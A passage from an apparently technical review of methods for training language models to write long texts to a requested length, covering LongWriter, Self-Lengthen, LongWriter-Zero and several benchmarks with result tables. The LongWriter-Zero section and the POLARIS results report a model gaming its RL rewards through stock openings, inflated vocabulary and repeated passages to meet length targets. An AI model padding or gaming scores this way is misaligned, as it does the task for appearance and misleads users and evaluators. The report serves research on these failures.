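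Tu and colleagues had the same problem, since most of their instructions stated no word count. They changed the instructions instead of discarding examples. For 5,000 examples, they counted the words in each response and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the instruction to request exactly that number. The model's length score was 82.5 with the rewritten instructions and 80.0 without them, while its quality score hardly changed. Stating the length evidently helped, but much less than including the right kinds of task.

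A length target in the prompt is useful only if the model can relate the number to the amount of text it writes. *LARFT* describes models' weak sense of length as one of the main obstacles to length following, and trains models to judge the length of text as well as to write to a requested length.

### Better results from fewer examples

Chen and colleagues tested their 666 examples on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which was already a chat model. They mixed in ordinary examples to preserve the model's other abilities. In the table, the third column is the number of long examples times the number of passes through the data. The overall score is the average of the length and quality scores.

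| Training data | Passes | Long examples seen, counting repeats | Length score | Quality score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0 | 48.9 | 85.9 | 67.4 |
| All 6,000 with 6,000 ordinary examples | 2 | 12,000 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| All 6,000 with 180,000 ordinary examples | 1 | 6,000 | 64.6 | 79.4 | 72.0 |
| The 666 alone | 4 | 2,664 | 70.4 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| The 666 with 13,320 ordinary examples | 2 | 1,332 | 75.6 | 83.4 | 79.5 |

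Among the four trained versions, the length score rose as the number of long examples seen in training fell. The share of long examples does not explain the results either, since it was 50% in the mixture with the lowest score and 4.8% in the one with the highest.

Overshooting on short requests may be part of the reason. Just over half of the LongBench-Write prompts request less than 2,000 words. In the mixture with the lowest length score, half of the training responses were long, and most of those had no length stated in the request, so the model may have learned to write too much in general. The overall averages cannot confirm this, because a response lowers the score whether it is too long or too short.

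The table also doesn't separate the effect of choosing well-matched examples from the effect of using fewer. Training on 666 examples drawn at random from LongWriter-6k would have separated the two. Chen and colleagues selected the examples with the same formula they later used to measure length following, as Bai and colleagues did when choosing responses for DPO. The quality score is a more independent check, and it was also higher with the 666 examples than with all 6,000.

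The same recipe raised GLM-4-9B-chat's overall score from 67.8 to 79.9, almost equal to LongWriter-9B's 80.5. Counting repeats, Chen and colleagues trained it on 27,972 examples, less than 4% of the 744,000 that Bai and colleagues used for LongWriter-9B. Much of the reduction comes from starting with a chat model instead of a base model. Counting only the long examples, Chen and colleagues still used just 5.6% as many (1,332 compared with 24,000).

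Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved, from an overall score of 75.8 to 82.8. It had the same training followed by two more passes through the 666 examples with smaller parameter updates.

A small number of well-matched examples can thus be enough, but there is a lower limit. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned an image-reading model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, separately on three sets of 10,000 examples with average response lengths of about 800, 1,800 and 2,800 words. About 100 responses (1%) in the second set had more than 4,000 words, but the model trained on that set could not reach that length. Only the model trained on the third set could, and 21% of the responses in that set were that long.

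This matches the GLM-4 data, where about 180 long responses were also too few. The number of examples needed probably depends on how clearly their prompts show that a long response is wanted, which none of these experiments measured.

Every version of Qwen2-7B-Instruct trained on long examples lost some quality, and even the best fell from 85.9 to 83.4. One possible cause is that other models had written the responses. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) added length requirements to existing training data and found that models learned to follow them more closely. Response quality could change if the data came from a source other than the model being trained, but training a model on its own responses avoided this.

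## Self-Lengthen and longer output without a stronger teacher

LongWriter-9B learned to write at length from GPT-4o's texts. Bai and colleagues argued in August 2024, and again in the 2025 conference version of their paper, that a model could not exceed its length limit by training repeatedly on its own responses, because those responses have the same limit. Between the two versions, Quan and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team published Self-Lengthen, a method by which a chat model produces its own long training examples.

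### How a response doubles in length

Self-Lengthen starts with two copies of one chat model. The Generator answers an instruction, and the Extender turns the answer into a longer one. Simply prompting the Extender to lengthen the whole answer soon stops working because its output length is also limited, so the method expands the answer in two stages.

Suppose the Generator has written 1,000 words. The Extender receives only the first 500 and expands them to nearly 1,000. The software drops the last third, which leaves about 667 words. The Extender then receives the full original response and these 667 words as the opening of the new version. It continues from there, rewriting the dropped part and expanding the second half. The new version has about 2,000 words, but the Extender wrote no more than about 1,333 of them in a single call.

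The opening shows the model how much detail to add, and dropping the last third removes any premature ending. The paper gives one full example, a 553-word story about a boy named Max who finds a magical book in his attic. The expanded first half ended with Max looking back on his discovery and smiling, with half the story still to come. Without the cut, the Extender would have had to continue a text that had already ended. GLM-4-9B-chat broke down when a blocked stop token forced it to do the same.

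The software makes three such passes before any training. Max's story grew to 1,071 words, then 1,325, then 1,538. The gains shrank from 94% to 24% and then 16%, so the untrained Extender may have been approaching a limit, though one story is weak evidence. The Extender's instructions are to enrich the text instead of continuing it, and the longest version has essentially the same plot as the shortest. Most of the added words describe the attic, the book and Max's feelings, and the story uses the phrase "with an otherworldly allure" for two different objects that draw him in.

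### Filtering and training

Before training, the software discards extended responses that are less than 120% of the original length, so a 1,000-word response must grow to at least 1,200 words. It also removes texts that repeat themselves heavily, don't end with normal punctuation or switch to the wrong language. The punctuation check should prevent unfinished stories like those from the model trained on Suri.

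Quan and colleagues then sample the remaining responses in a way that favors long ones. If r is a response's rank by length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, the chance of keeping it is

max(0, 1 − 2(1 − r)³)

Sampling therefore always removes the shortest fifth of responses, keeps a response of median length 75% of the time, and almost always keeps the longest. By this formula, it removes about 40% of responses overall, though the paper reports about half. Without this step, length grew more slowly and quality was no better.

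The Generator next trains to write the extended response directly from the instruction. The Extender trains to produce the same text from the Generator's original response, with 15% of the lines removed at random so that it learns to fill gaps. Both then begin another round, starting from longer responses. The responses' average length roughly doubled with each round, from 1,000 words to about 8,000 after three rounds, while the quality ratings GPT-4o gave them fell only slightly.

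The Generator has learned to write long texts but not to match a requested word count, because its instructions put little emphasis on length. To build fine-tuning data for the final model, Quan and colleagues collect responses from all the rounds, count the words in each, and have the original chat model add a matching length requirement to the instruction.

### Comparison with human texts and GPT-4o's texts

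Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of long training data on two chat models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first dataset came from Self-Lengthen. The second contained human-written texts, 3,000 in English from Suri and 3,000 in Chinese. The third contained responses that GPT-4o wrote using LongWriter's plan-and-write method. They added length requirements to the instructions in the last two datasets as well, because the original versions had given much worse results.

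The Self-Lengthen paper's test, LonGen, has 240 prompts based on real user requests, half in Chinese and half in English, for texts of 2,000 to 8,000 words. Each prompt specifies an approximate length, a range, a minimum or a maximum. If a prompt asks for about 5,000 words, a response of 4,000 to 6,000 words gets full marks for length, and one of 2,000 or fewer gets zero. GPT-4o rated quality. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

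| Chat model | Added training data | Length score, all requests | Length score, 6,000 to 8,000 words | Quality score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 3.4 | 0 | 81.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Human texts | 58.3 | 43.7 | 85.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4o, plan-and-write | 58.5 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | Self-Lengthen | 60.5 | 47.1 | 85.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.4 | 0 | 79.4 | 69.7 |
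| Llama-3.1-8B | Human texts | 18.5 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o, plan-and-write | 49.4 | 28.1 | 82.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Lengthen | 51.6 | 32.2 | 83.4 | 67.0 |

Self-Lengthen beat the GPT-4o data by about two points on length and less than one on quality. Without repeated training runs, those gaps are too small to show which is better. More importantly, a 7-billion-parameter model's own texts were about as useful for training as those of a far stronger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested without extra training, scored 46.0 on length.

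The human texts also worked on Qwen2, although Bai and colleagues saw no gain from 6,000 backtranslated examples. The added length requirements are a likely reason for the difference, but Quan and colleagues also used different texts and started from a chat model. The human texts failed badly on Llama. The Llama model trained on them often repeated itself, which helps explain why it had the best length score of the three trained Llama models on the longest requests but by far the worst quality.

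The Llama quality scores probably rest on very few responses. GPT-4o gave whole-number ratings, and the averages for the separate aspects of quality are fractions that would come from 15 or 17 responses per model, not 240. The drop from 79.4 to 43.0 is too large to dismiss because of a small sample, but Self-Lengthen's lead on Llama is weak evidence that it produces better responses.

The final models also fell short of the Generator's 8,000 words. On the longest requests, Self-Lengthen's Qwen2 model scored 77.5 when the prompt set a maximum word count, where a response half that long is enough for full marks. It scored only 30.8 when the prompt set a minimum. If every response had fallen short by the same proportion, a score of 30.8 would mean each was about 65% of the minimum length.

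After Self-Lengthen training, Qwen2 lost 0.4 points on MMLU and Llama lost 2.7. Quan and colleagues call the effect on general abilities negligible, which is fair for Qwen2 but less so for Llama. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese chat ability scored out of 10, Qwen2 fell from 7.06 to 6.99 and Llama rose from 4.61 to 5.04.

Human raters judged 15 instruction-response pairs from each method's training data. They preferred Self-Lengthen's responses to both the human texts and GPT-4o's. The sample is small, and because the texts were so long, the raters used summaries and comments by GPT-4o. They also rated plan-and-write texts by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored well below Self-Lengthen's. A model trained on these texts would have been a useful comparison, since they don't need a stronger teacher either, but for plan-and-write the paper reports results only for models trained on GPT-4o's texts.

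### The output length of Qwen2.5

Quan and colleagues credit their method with increasing output length from 1,000 to 8,000 words. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) reports a smaller increase, from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 6,000 English words.

The report also describes the training data differently. It cites the Self-Lengthen paper for its long-response datasets, but the procedure it describes is backtranslation. The developers took long texts from the pretraining data, generated instructions for them, imposed length constraints and used Qwen2 to filter out poor pairs. Self-Lengthen may have supplied some of the examples, but we can't tell from the released models how much it contributed. The models do suggest that backtranslation from pretraining text can work at scale, even though it failed in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

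### Whether a model can train past its own limit

Self-Lengthen disproves the broad form of Bai and colleagues' claim, that fine-tuning a model on its own output cannot raise the limit, but it is consistent with their explanation of the limit. In every round, the Generator trains on responses longer than those it has just written, and then writes longer responses itself. The training responses are longer because the work is split over several calls, as in AgentWrite, but here the model being trained can write them itself.

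The narrower claim concerns a model trained on its own ordinary responses, each generated in a single call. Quan and colleagues could have tested this by running the same rounds without the Extender, but they report no such experiment. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues ran a similar loop for traits such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave a model a trait, had it answer prompts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the process. The trait usually persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round it stayed roughly constant, and the few cases of growth were fragile. In one, raising the number of initial examples from 24 to 26 turned growth into decay. Roe and colleagues did not study length, but if length behaves like these traits, repeatedly training a model on its ordinary responses would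 leave the limit roughly unchanged.

Selecting longer responses for training changes this, even without an Extender. Suppose a model's responses to a request average 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 100. Keeping the longer half raises the average to about 1,080. If the model learned to match that average in each round, and the standard deviation grew in proportion, its responses would become eight times as long after 27 rounds, compared with three for Self-Lengthen. In principle, then, a model can exceed its length limit by training on its own responses, as long as they vary in length and someone keeps the long ones.

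Small models have exceeded their length limits in a single call. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 14 million parameters to copy strings of 1 to 10 digits. In each later round, the model copied strings one digit longer than before and then trained on its own answers. After about 100 rounds, it copied strings of more than 120 digits perfectly. The method works because a model trained up to one length can often copy slightly longer strings, which then become training data for the next round.

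The same loop can also make a model worse. When Lee and colleagues tried it on ordinary addition, the model's performance collapsed within a few rounds. Its wrong answers at new lengths were often too short, and training on them made the next round worse. Removing answers noticeably shorter than the longest in their batch kept accuracy above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. Self-Lengthen's 120% rule has a similar function.

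Chat models overshoot their training lengths less, so self-training has less to build on. In Bai and colleagues' filtering experiment, only the version of GLM-4-9B with the lowest length cap wrote more than its longest training example. Training the other two versions on their own responses would lower the limit, unless the developer selected the longest responses. In a copying task, the input string also determines how long the answer should be, whereas an essay can end almost anywhere.

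*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes BOLT, a 2025 method that gets an ordinary chat model to write long reasoning by putting a few worked solutions in its prompt. The model then trains on this reasoning, with no teacher model to copy, and a further stage rewards good final answers. BOLT's developers applied it to models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. As in Self-Lengthen, the model first produces longer text with outside help and then learns to produce it unaided.

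## Reinforcement learning without long example responses

Self-Lengthen still trains on long example responses, although the model writes them itself. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need them. The model answers the same prompt several times, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. *LongWriter-Zero* applied RL to the base model Qwen2.5-32B to test whether it could learn to write at length from scores.

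### How a length reward works

They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt. If a group of G responses earns rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one.

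One of the three rewards was for length. Another model, QwQ-32B, read each prompt and estimated a suitable range of word counts. If the prompt stated a length, the range was within 10% of it, so a request for 3,000 words gave a target of 2,700 to 3,300. For a response of n words and a target from L_lower to L_upper, the reward is

n / L_lower if n < L_lower

1 if L_lower ≤ n ≤ L_upper

(L_max − n) / (L_max − L_upper) if n > L_upper

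where L_max is the length at which the reward reaches zero. With the target of 2,700 to 3,300 words, a response of 1,500 words earns 1,500/2,700, or 0.56. The paper gives no value for L_max. If it were 12,000 words, the highest target the researchers allowed, a response of 4,500 words would earn 0.86, so writing 1,500 words too many would cost much less than writing 1,500 too few.

Suppose the model answers this request four times, with 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 words. All four responses are far too short and receive rewards between 0.30 and 0.52. But GRPO only compares their rewards with one another, so on length alone the longest has an advantage of +1.3 and the shortest −1.3. The next responses will probably be a little longer, and the same comparison is then made among those. This is much like repeatedly training the model on the longer half of its own responses. If all four responses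 were the same length, the model would learn nothing about length from them.

RL also trains stopping behavior more directly than supervised fine-tuning, which relies on examples that continue. When a response ends too early and gets a negative advantage, the RL update lowers the probability of the stop token at the position where the model produced it.

### Rewards for quality and format

A model could satisfy the length reward with padding, so the second reward was for writing quality. It came from a reward model, a network that gives a response a score r. The researchers built it on Qwen2.5-72B and trained it on pairs of responses that people had compared. If people preferred response y_w to response y_l for prompt x, the loss is

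−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the first response is the better one. The researchers acknowledge that this reward does not check detailed facts.

The third reward, for format, required one section of thinking followed by one answer and penalized repeated content. The length reward counts a copied paragraph the same as a new one, and copying is much easier than developing a subject. The researchers put the three rewards on a common scale within each group before averaging them. Otherwise, a reward with larger numbers could have dominated the average.

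The model still exploited the rewards by using stock openings such as "Early morning", adding sophisticated-sounding words that raised its quality reward, and repeating earlier passages with slight changes to reach length targets. Stronger checks made these exploits less common but did not eliminate them. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that current reward models generally judge long responses poorly, and that their accuracy varies with the length of the response and the position of an error within it.

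### Comparison with supervised training

The researchers compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on their own test, Arena-Write. It has 100 prompts, 40 of which call for more than 2,000 words. Qwen2.5-72B compares each response with those of six other models, and the results determine an Elo rating, like those used in chess. The researchers trained the supervised models on LongWriter-6k and writing conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users. They started some runs from Qwen2.5-32B and others from a version they had pretrained on another 30 billion tokens. The table also gives scores out of 10 on WritingBench, where a smaller model rates each response separately.

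| Training | Thinks before answering | Further pretraining | Arena-Write rating | WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | No | 964 | 8.08 |
| Supervised | No | Yes | 971 | Not reported |
| RL | No | No | 668 | 8.04 |
| RL | Yes | No | 1,221 | 8.12 |
| RL | Yes | Yes | 1,447 | 8.69 |

The advantage of RL over supervised training depends on thinking. Without further pretraining, RL with thinking was rated 257 points above supervised training, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 81% of comparisons. RL without thinking raised the rating from about 200 to 668, still 296 points below supervised training.

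The experiment cannot separate the two completely, because the researchers did not train a supervised model to think first. Writing a plan first barely helped LongWriter-9B, but that model had learned to imitate GPT-4o's plans, whereas RL reinforces whatever thinking leads to a better response. The thinking grew longer during RL, then levelled off. The researchers suggest that beyond a certain point, additional thinking amounts to drafting the text in advance and uses up space in the context window.

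The result on WritingBench is much less impressive. Without further pretraining, RL with thinking beat supervised training by only 0.04 points. The researchers warn that a single judge's scores can bunch together for strong models, which may hide real differences. But Arena-Write may exaggerate them, because the researchers built the quality reward on the same model that serves as its judge. RL may therefore have trained the writing model to produce text that this judge scores highly.

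Two further checks used about 200 other prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the finished model won more than 62% of comparisons against each of six strong models, counting ties as half a win. Human annotators also preferred it to the two models they compared it with, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though by smaller margins. These results make it unlikely that the high rating comes only from one judge's preferences. Neither check included the supervised models, so the results do not show how much better RL is than supervised training.

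The full procedure also worked on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 1,198 on Arena-Write, compared with 744 for the Qwen team's chat version.

### The claim to use no annotated or synthetic data

The RL stage in *LongWriter-Zero* used no long example responses. The abstract's claim that the method works "without relying on any annotated or synthetic data" is true only in this sense, because people labelled the pairs used for the quality reward, and QwQ-32B chose the prompts and estimated the target lengths.

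About 85% of the further pretraining data came from Chinese and English fiction and nonfiction, mainly books, and 1% was synthetic reasoning that the researchers had collected from their first RL model with thinking. Since the further pretraining used 30 billion tokens, that 1% is 300 million tokens, roughly six times as much text as LongWriter-6k. The paper does not specify whether these samples included the final responses as well as the reasoning. If they did, the best model had trained on long synthetic responses after all.

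This stage had a large effect by itself. The further-pretrained model rated over 1,000 on Arena-Write before RL began, higher than the 971 it reached with supervised training instead of RL. Part of the 476-point gap between the two final models therefore comes from the starting model and the thinking prompt. The model rated 1,221 is a better test of whether RL needs long examples, because it had neither the extra books nor the distilled reasoning.

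### How much the model writes

The ratings measure which response a judge prefers, so they are weak evidence of how much a model can write. During RL, the researchers capped responses at 14,000 tokens, including the thinking. That is at most about 10,500 English words, so the model could not generate anything longer during this training. The paper does not report a maximum length.

The finished model's length score on LongBench-Write was 84.2. LongWriter-9B, which is less than a third as large, scored 82.6 after DPO. Both scores are averages that include the benchmark's many short requests.

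In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) independently tested the model on 180 prompts for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. They also trained three models from Qwen3.5-9B, which could already write long stories. The table gives story length as a multiple of the requested length, so 1.00 is an exact match. The last column gives GPT-5.4's quality scores for the stories, on a scale from −159 to 108, where human stories averaged 71.4.

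| Model | 1,000 to 2,000 words | 2,000 to 3,000 | 4,000 to 6,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 | Quality at 8,000 to 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 2.55 | 3.52 | 1.88 | 1.03 | −41.2 |
| LongWriter-8B | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 0.71 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.88 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, supervised | 3.98 | 3.30 | 1.69 | 0.91 | −71.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, RL | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 37.7 |
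| Qwen3.5-9B, RL with human stories | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 44.1 |

LongWriter-Zero wrote about 10,000 words for nearly every request. Its median response was 10,990 words when the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 and 10,863 when it asked for 8,000 to 12,000. Both are close to the most the training cap allowed. In a typical story, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier lines, and changing the sampling settings did not prevent this. The format reward evidently did not stop the model from padding its responses with repetition.

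The failure depended on the prompts. On LongBench-Write and WritingBench, the same model wrote 2,500 to 3,400 words on average and repeated itself far less. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that their detailed story prompts are unlike those the model saw in training. But in their run of LongBench-Write, the model scored 73.0 for length, slightly below LongWriter-8B's 75.9. RL can get a model to write about 10,000 words without long example responses in its RL data, but this test provides no evidence that RL is better than supervised training at getting models to follow requested lengths.

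### Training on short stories

Rajendhran and colleagues trained their own models with 1,388 human stories, none longer than 4,000 words. The supervised version learned to reproduce the stories. In the RL version, Gemini 3 Flash scored the quality of the model's own attempts, with penalties for repetition and for missing the requested length.

The supervised model wrote roughly 8,000 to 9,000 words for almost any request above 2,000 words, about twice the length of the longest story it had trained on. The longest training example therefore does not always set the limit. But the model had also largely stopped producing coherent stories. Its nearly constant output length suggests that it often failed to stop and ran into the output cap, though the researchers do not report how often this happened. Training on short examples can thus make a model fail to stop, as well as make it stop early.

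The RL version wrote about 7,000 words when asked for 8,000 to 12,000, so training on shorter stories did not limit it to 4,000 words. The original model had come closer to the requested lengths, but RL raised quality at those lengths from −11.8 to 37.7.

The third version added human stories to RL. For each prompt, it calculated an advantage for five of its own attempts and for the human story, using the mean and standard deviation of the attempts' rewards. It trained on the human story at up to 0.4 times the normal weight. This raised quality further, from 49.7 to 52.1 over all lengths and from 37.7 to 44.1 on the longest requests. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. The larger one suggests that examples can help alongside RL even when they are much shorter than the texts the model must write.

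### Later reward designs

Several newer methods try to give the model more precise feedback. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses lists of criteria both to guide the writing and to score it. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models with a judge that writes its own criteria for each prompt. To score a response, the judge compares it with another of the model's responses and gives it +2 points if it wins and −2 if it loses. A long-form response loses up to 5 points if it falls below a minimum length, and another 5 if the model did not write a plan first.

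Under these scores, length matters more than winning. If both responses have plans, one that wins but is far too short scores 2 − 5 = −3, while one that loses but is long enough scores −2. Long-form responses have no penalty for excess length, so only the judge can discourage padding. Wei and colleagues use no reference answers, but they trained the judge on about 49,000 existing preference comparisons. They also call the model's ability to tell which tasks need a plan emergent, although the reward directly penalizes a wrong choice.

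A single score for a whole document creates another problem, because it does not identify the parts that were good or bad. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026), a paper on scientific writing, lists such sparse rewards among the main obstacles to using RL on long texts. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, analyzed the effect. Suppose a report has T sections with scores r_1 to r_T, and the model receives only their sum. The reward for section t is then

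r_t + (the sum of all the other sections' scores)

If the section scores vary independently and by equal amounts, a section's own quality accounts for only 1/T of the variation in its reward, where T is the number of sections. In a five-section report, that is one fifth, so training may discourage a good section because the other four were bad. The problem grows with the number of sections.

Their solution is to score each section separately. The model writes eight versions of one section, each continuing the same earlier text, and GRPO compares only those eight with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores how well each version fits its title, follows from the earlier text and addresses the user's question. On a test of research reports, Qwen3-32B scored 35.9 out of 100 before RL, 36.0 after RL with one score per document and 38.8 after RL with a score for each section. The corresponding scores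 for Qwen3-8B were 29.5, 33.4 and 35.6.

Finer scoring accounted for only part of the benefit. When Xu and colleagues scored the sections of Qwen3-8B's reports separately but trained on the total, the result was 34.2, so comparing versions of the same section also helped. Human annotators preferred the section-trained model to the document-trained one in 56% of comparisons. The paper's average ranks suggest a larger difference, but they cannot all be correct, because they add up to 6.97 and the ranks of three reports must add up to 6.

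The gain is in quality, since the reports were only about 6,400 tokens, or 4,800 words, long. During training, the model also received an outline, the title of the next section and the text of the earlier ones, much as it would in AgentWrite. The training therefore covered how to write good sections, but not when to begin the next one or end the whole text.

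## How long released models write in 2025 and 2026

None of the eight chat models that Bai and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged more than about 2,000 words, however much the prompt requested. Many later models write more. By 2026, the best commercial models could produce a story of about 10,000 words in one response, while several open models still stopped between 2,000 and 4,000 words. Tests of released models are hard to compare because some prompts state an exact length, some a minimum or maximum, and some no length.

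### Twenty-six models in 2025

*LIFEBench*, published in May 2025, has the widest range of requests. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, are made up of 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarize. Each task is given with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters), and each length is set as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, for a total of 10,800 prompts.

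If d is the difference between the actual and the requested length, divided by the requested length, the score for an exact request is

100 × e^(5d) if the response is too short (d < 0)

100 × e^(−2d) otherwise

A response that is 10% too short scores 61, one that is 10% too long scores 82, and one that is half the requested length scores 8. The half-length response would score 50 on LongBench-Write's length measure.

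This formula is so strict that the results look worse than they are. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average score for exact requests, 75.4, and missed the requested length by 13% on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode scored 61.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0. The other 23 models scored below 60. A model would score about 60 if every response were a little over 10% too short.

The averages are also a poor measure of performance on long texts, since eight of the ten requested lengths are 2,048 words or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37 as the requested length rose from 256 to 2,048 words. At 4,096 and 8,192 words, no model consistently scored above 40, which is the score for a response that is 18% too short.

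In a further test, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or for a length close to the model's output cap if the cap was lower. They removed responses with repeated content. Among the longest tenth of each model's remaining responses, only seven models reached the requested length, all from the Claude and Qwen families. Among the longest quarter, only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B did. The Qwen models had fairly low caps, so their targets were shorter. Most of the models that failed stopped far below their caps, so a higher cap would not have helped them.

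The 3,000-token figure from *WritingBench*, which only LongWriter and Alibaba's Qwen-Max clearly exceeded, is weaker evidence of a limit. The test allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, but only 214 of its 1,239 prompts specify a length, so the figure mostly describes how much models write when they have no target. *WritingBench* also left out length ranges with fewer than five responses, which would hide an occasional very long response.

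### Writing more is different from writing the requested amount

*LIFEBench* included three models trained for long output. The table compares them with ordinary chat models from the same families. The mean deviation is the average size of the error as a share of the requested length.

| Model | Exact length: mean deviation | Exact length: score | "At least": score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70% | 38.1 | 71.8 |
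| LongWriter-8B | 102% | 31.9 | 79.0 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 40% | 35.2 | 68.3 |
| LongWriter-9B | 52% | 37.4 | 86.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 26.7 | 63.0 |
| Suri (I-ORPO) | 506% | 27.4 | 75.2 |

All three long-output models did better than their counterparts at reaching a minimum length. When the prompt asked for an exact length, LongWriter-8B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the other two did only slightly better than their counterparts.

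LongWriter-8B's mean deviation of 102% means that some of its responses were more than twice the requested length, since a response cannot be more than 100% too short. Some of the Suri model's responses must have been over six times too long. The shortest requests probably account for most of these large deviations, since a 100-word answer to a request for 16 words has a deviation of 525%.

On requests for 8,192 words, among the longest tested, the two LongWriter models scored 22 and 32 points higher than their counterparts. Training on long responses extended the range of lengths these models could produce but did not make them much better at choosing a length within that range.

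### Miscounting, early endings and refusals

To find out why responses missed their target lengths, the researchers asked each model to end its text with a count of the words it had written. In the examples they present, models wrote too much for short requests and undercounted their words, but wrote too little for long requests and overcounted. GLM-4-9B-chat repeated the number from the prompt, even when its response was far from that length.

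A model that gives a wrong count may still contain information about length. Merzouk and colleagues predicted the length of a response from a model's internal state with moderate accuracy. The information may be in a form that the model does not use to produce a count, and perhaps does not use to determine whether to stop.

The researchers also found what they call lazy strategies, such as ending a text early or declining to write it. These became much more common above 4,096 words and appeared, on average, in more than 10% of responses to requests for 8,192 words. Most of the shortfalls must therefore have had another cause. The researchers also observed refusals in a base model and conclude that both pretraining and safety training contribute to them. Short fine-tuning examples are therefore not the only source of this behavior.

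The researchers asked the 26 models to continue texts of increasing length, and 21 of them followed length instructions less well when the input was longer. LongWriter-8B's score fell the most, by 13.6 points. Summarization has the longest inputs in the benchmark, and 19 models got their lowest length scores on it.

Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to correct itself. In its thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft, counted the words and revised it if the count was wrong. This helped with short texts but failed with long ones. The paper concludes that reasoning models follow length instructions best, but that conclusion depends heavily on o3-mini's results. Across six pairs of models, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the same developer, the reasoning model scored higher in four and lower in two, with an average gain of only 0.4 points.

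### Training a model to count its own words

Several of the same researchers then tried to correct the miscounting directly. *LARFT* (March 2026) combines reinforcement learning on length with practice at counting. For a request of c words and a response of n words, the reward is

max(0, 1 − |n − c|/c)

For a 3,000-word request, responses of 1,500 and 4,500 words both score 0.5. The reward in *LongWriter-Zero* penalized excess length much less, which gives a model more incentive to pad.

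The software then puts each of the model's own responses in a new prompt, asks how many words the response contains, and trains the model to give the correct number. Responses of the wrong length are still useful for this training. The counting loss has a small weight, which starts at 0.01 and falls to zero by the end of training.

The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 prompts that requested 10 to 4,000 words. Scores on three tests of how well the models follow length instructions rose by about 21 points on average, while scores on general ability fell by 1.45 points. The strongest RL baseline scored 4.59 points lower, so most of the improvement came from training on length in any form, and the counting exercise added perhaps a fifth.

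*LARFT* stops at 4,000 words because of the output limits of the models it started from. It shows that training can make models follow length instructions more accurately in that range, but it does not test whether better counting lets a model write 10,000 words.

### How much length varies between runs

A single response to each prompt can misrepresent how much a model will write. He and colleagues therefore ran each prompt five times and measured length volatility, the standard deviation of the response lengths divided by their mean.

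When asked for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, LongWriter-8B averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866, a volatility (standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of 45%. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words with a volatility of 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a volatility of only 2%, but it stopped after two sections every time and averaged 176 words, too far below the target for its consistency to be useful.

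If a model had the same small chance of stopping at every token, the standard deviation of its response lengths would be almost equal to their mean, for a volatility of about 100%. If it always stopped at a fixed length, the volatility would be zero. LongWriter-8B's 45% lies between the two, though its volatility reached 103% at its worst. This doesn't mean that it stops at random, because a mixture of responses that end early and responses that repeat until they hit a cap would also vary widely, and He and colleagues saw both kinds of failure.

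The researchers also saw models skip sections. Some wrote the first few and then jumped to the last, so the text had an ending but was a fraction of the requested length. Models failed about half the time when a request had up to 50 sections, and every model failed above 50. The researchers' GLoBo method reduced volatility on the 100-section story to 14%. Most of the models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe the newest ones.

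### Stories of up to 12,000 words

Rajendhran and colleagues also gave their 180 story prompts to newer commercial and open models. The table gives story length as a multiple of the requested length.

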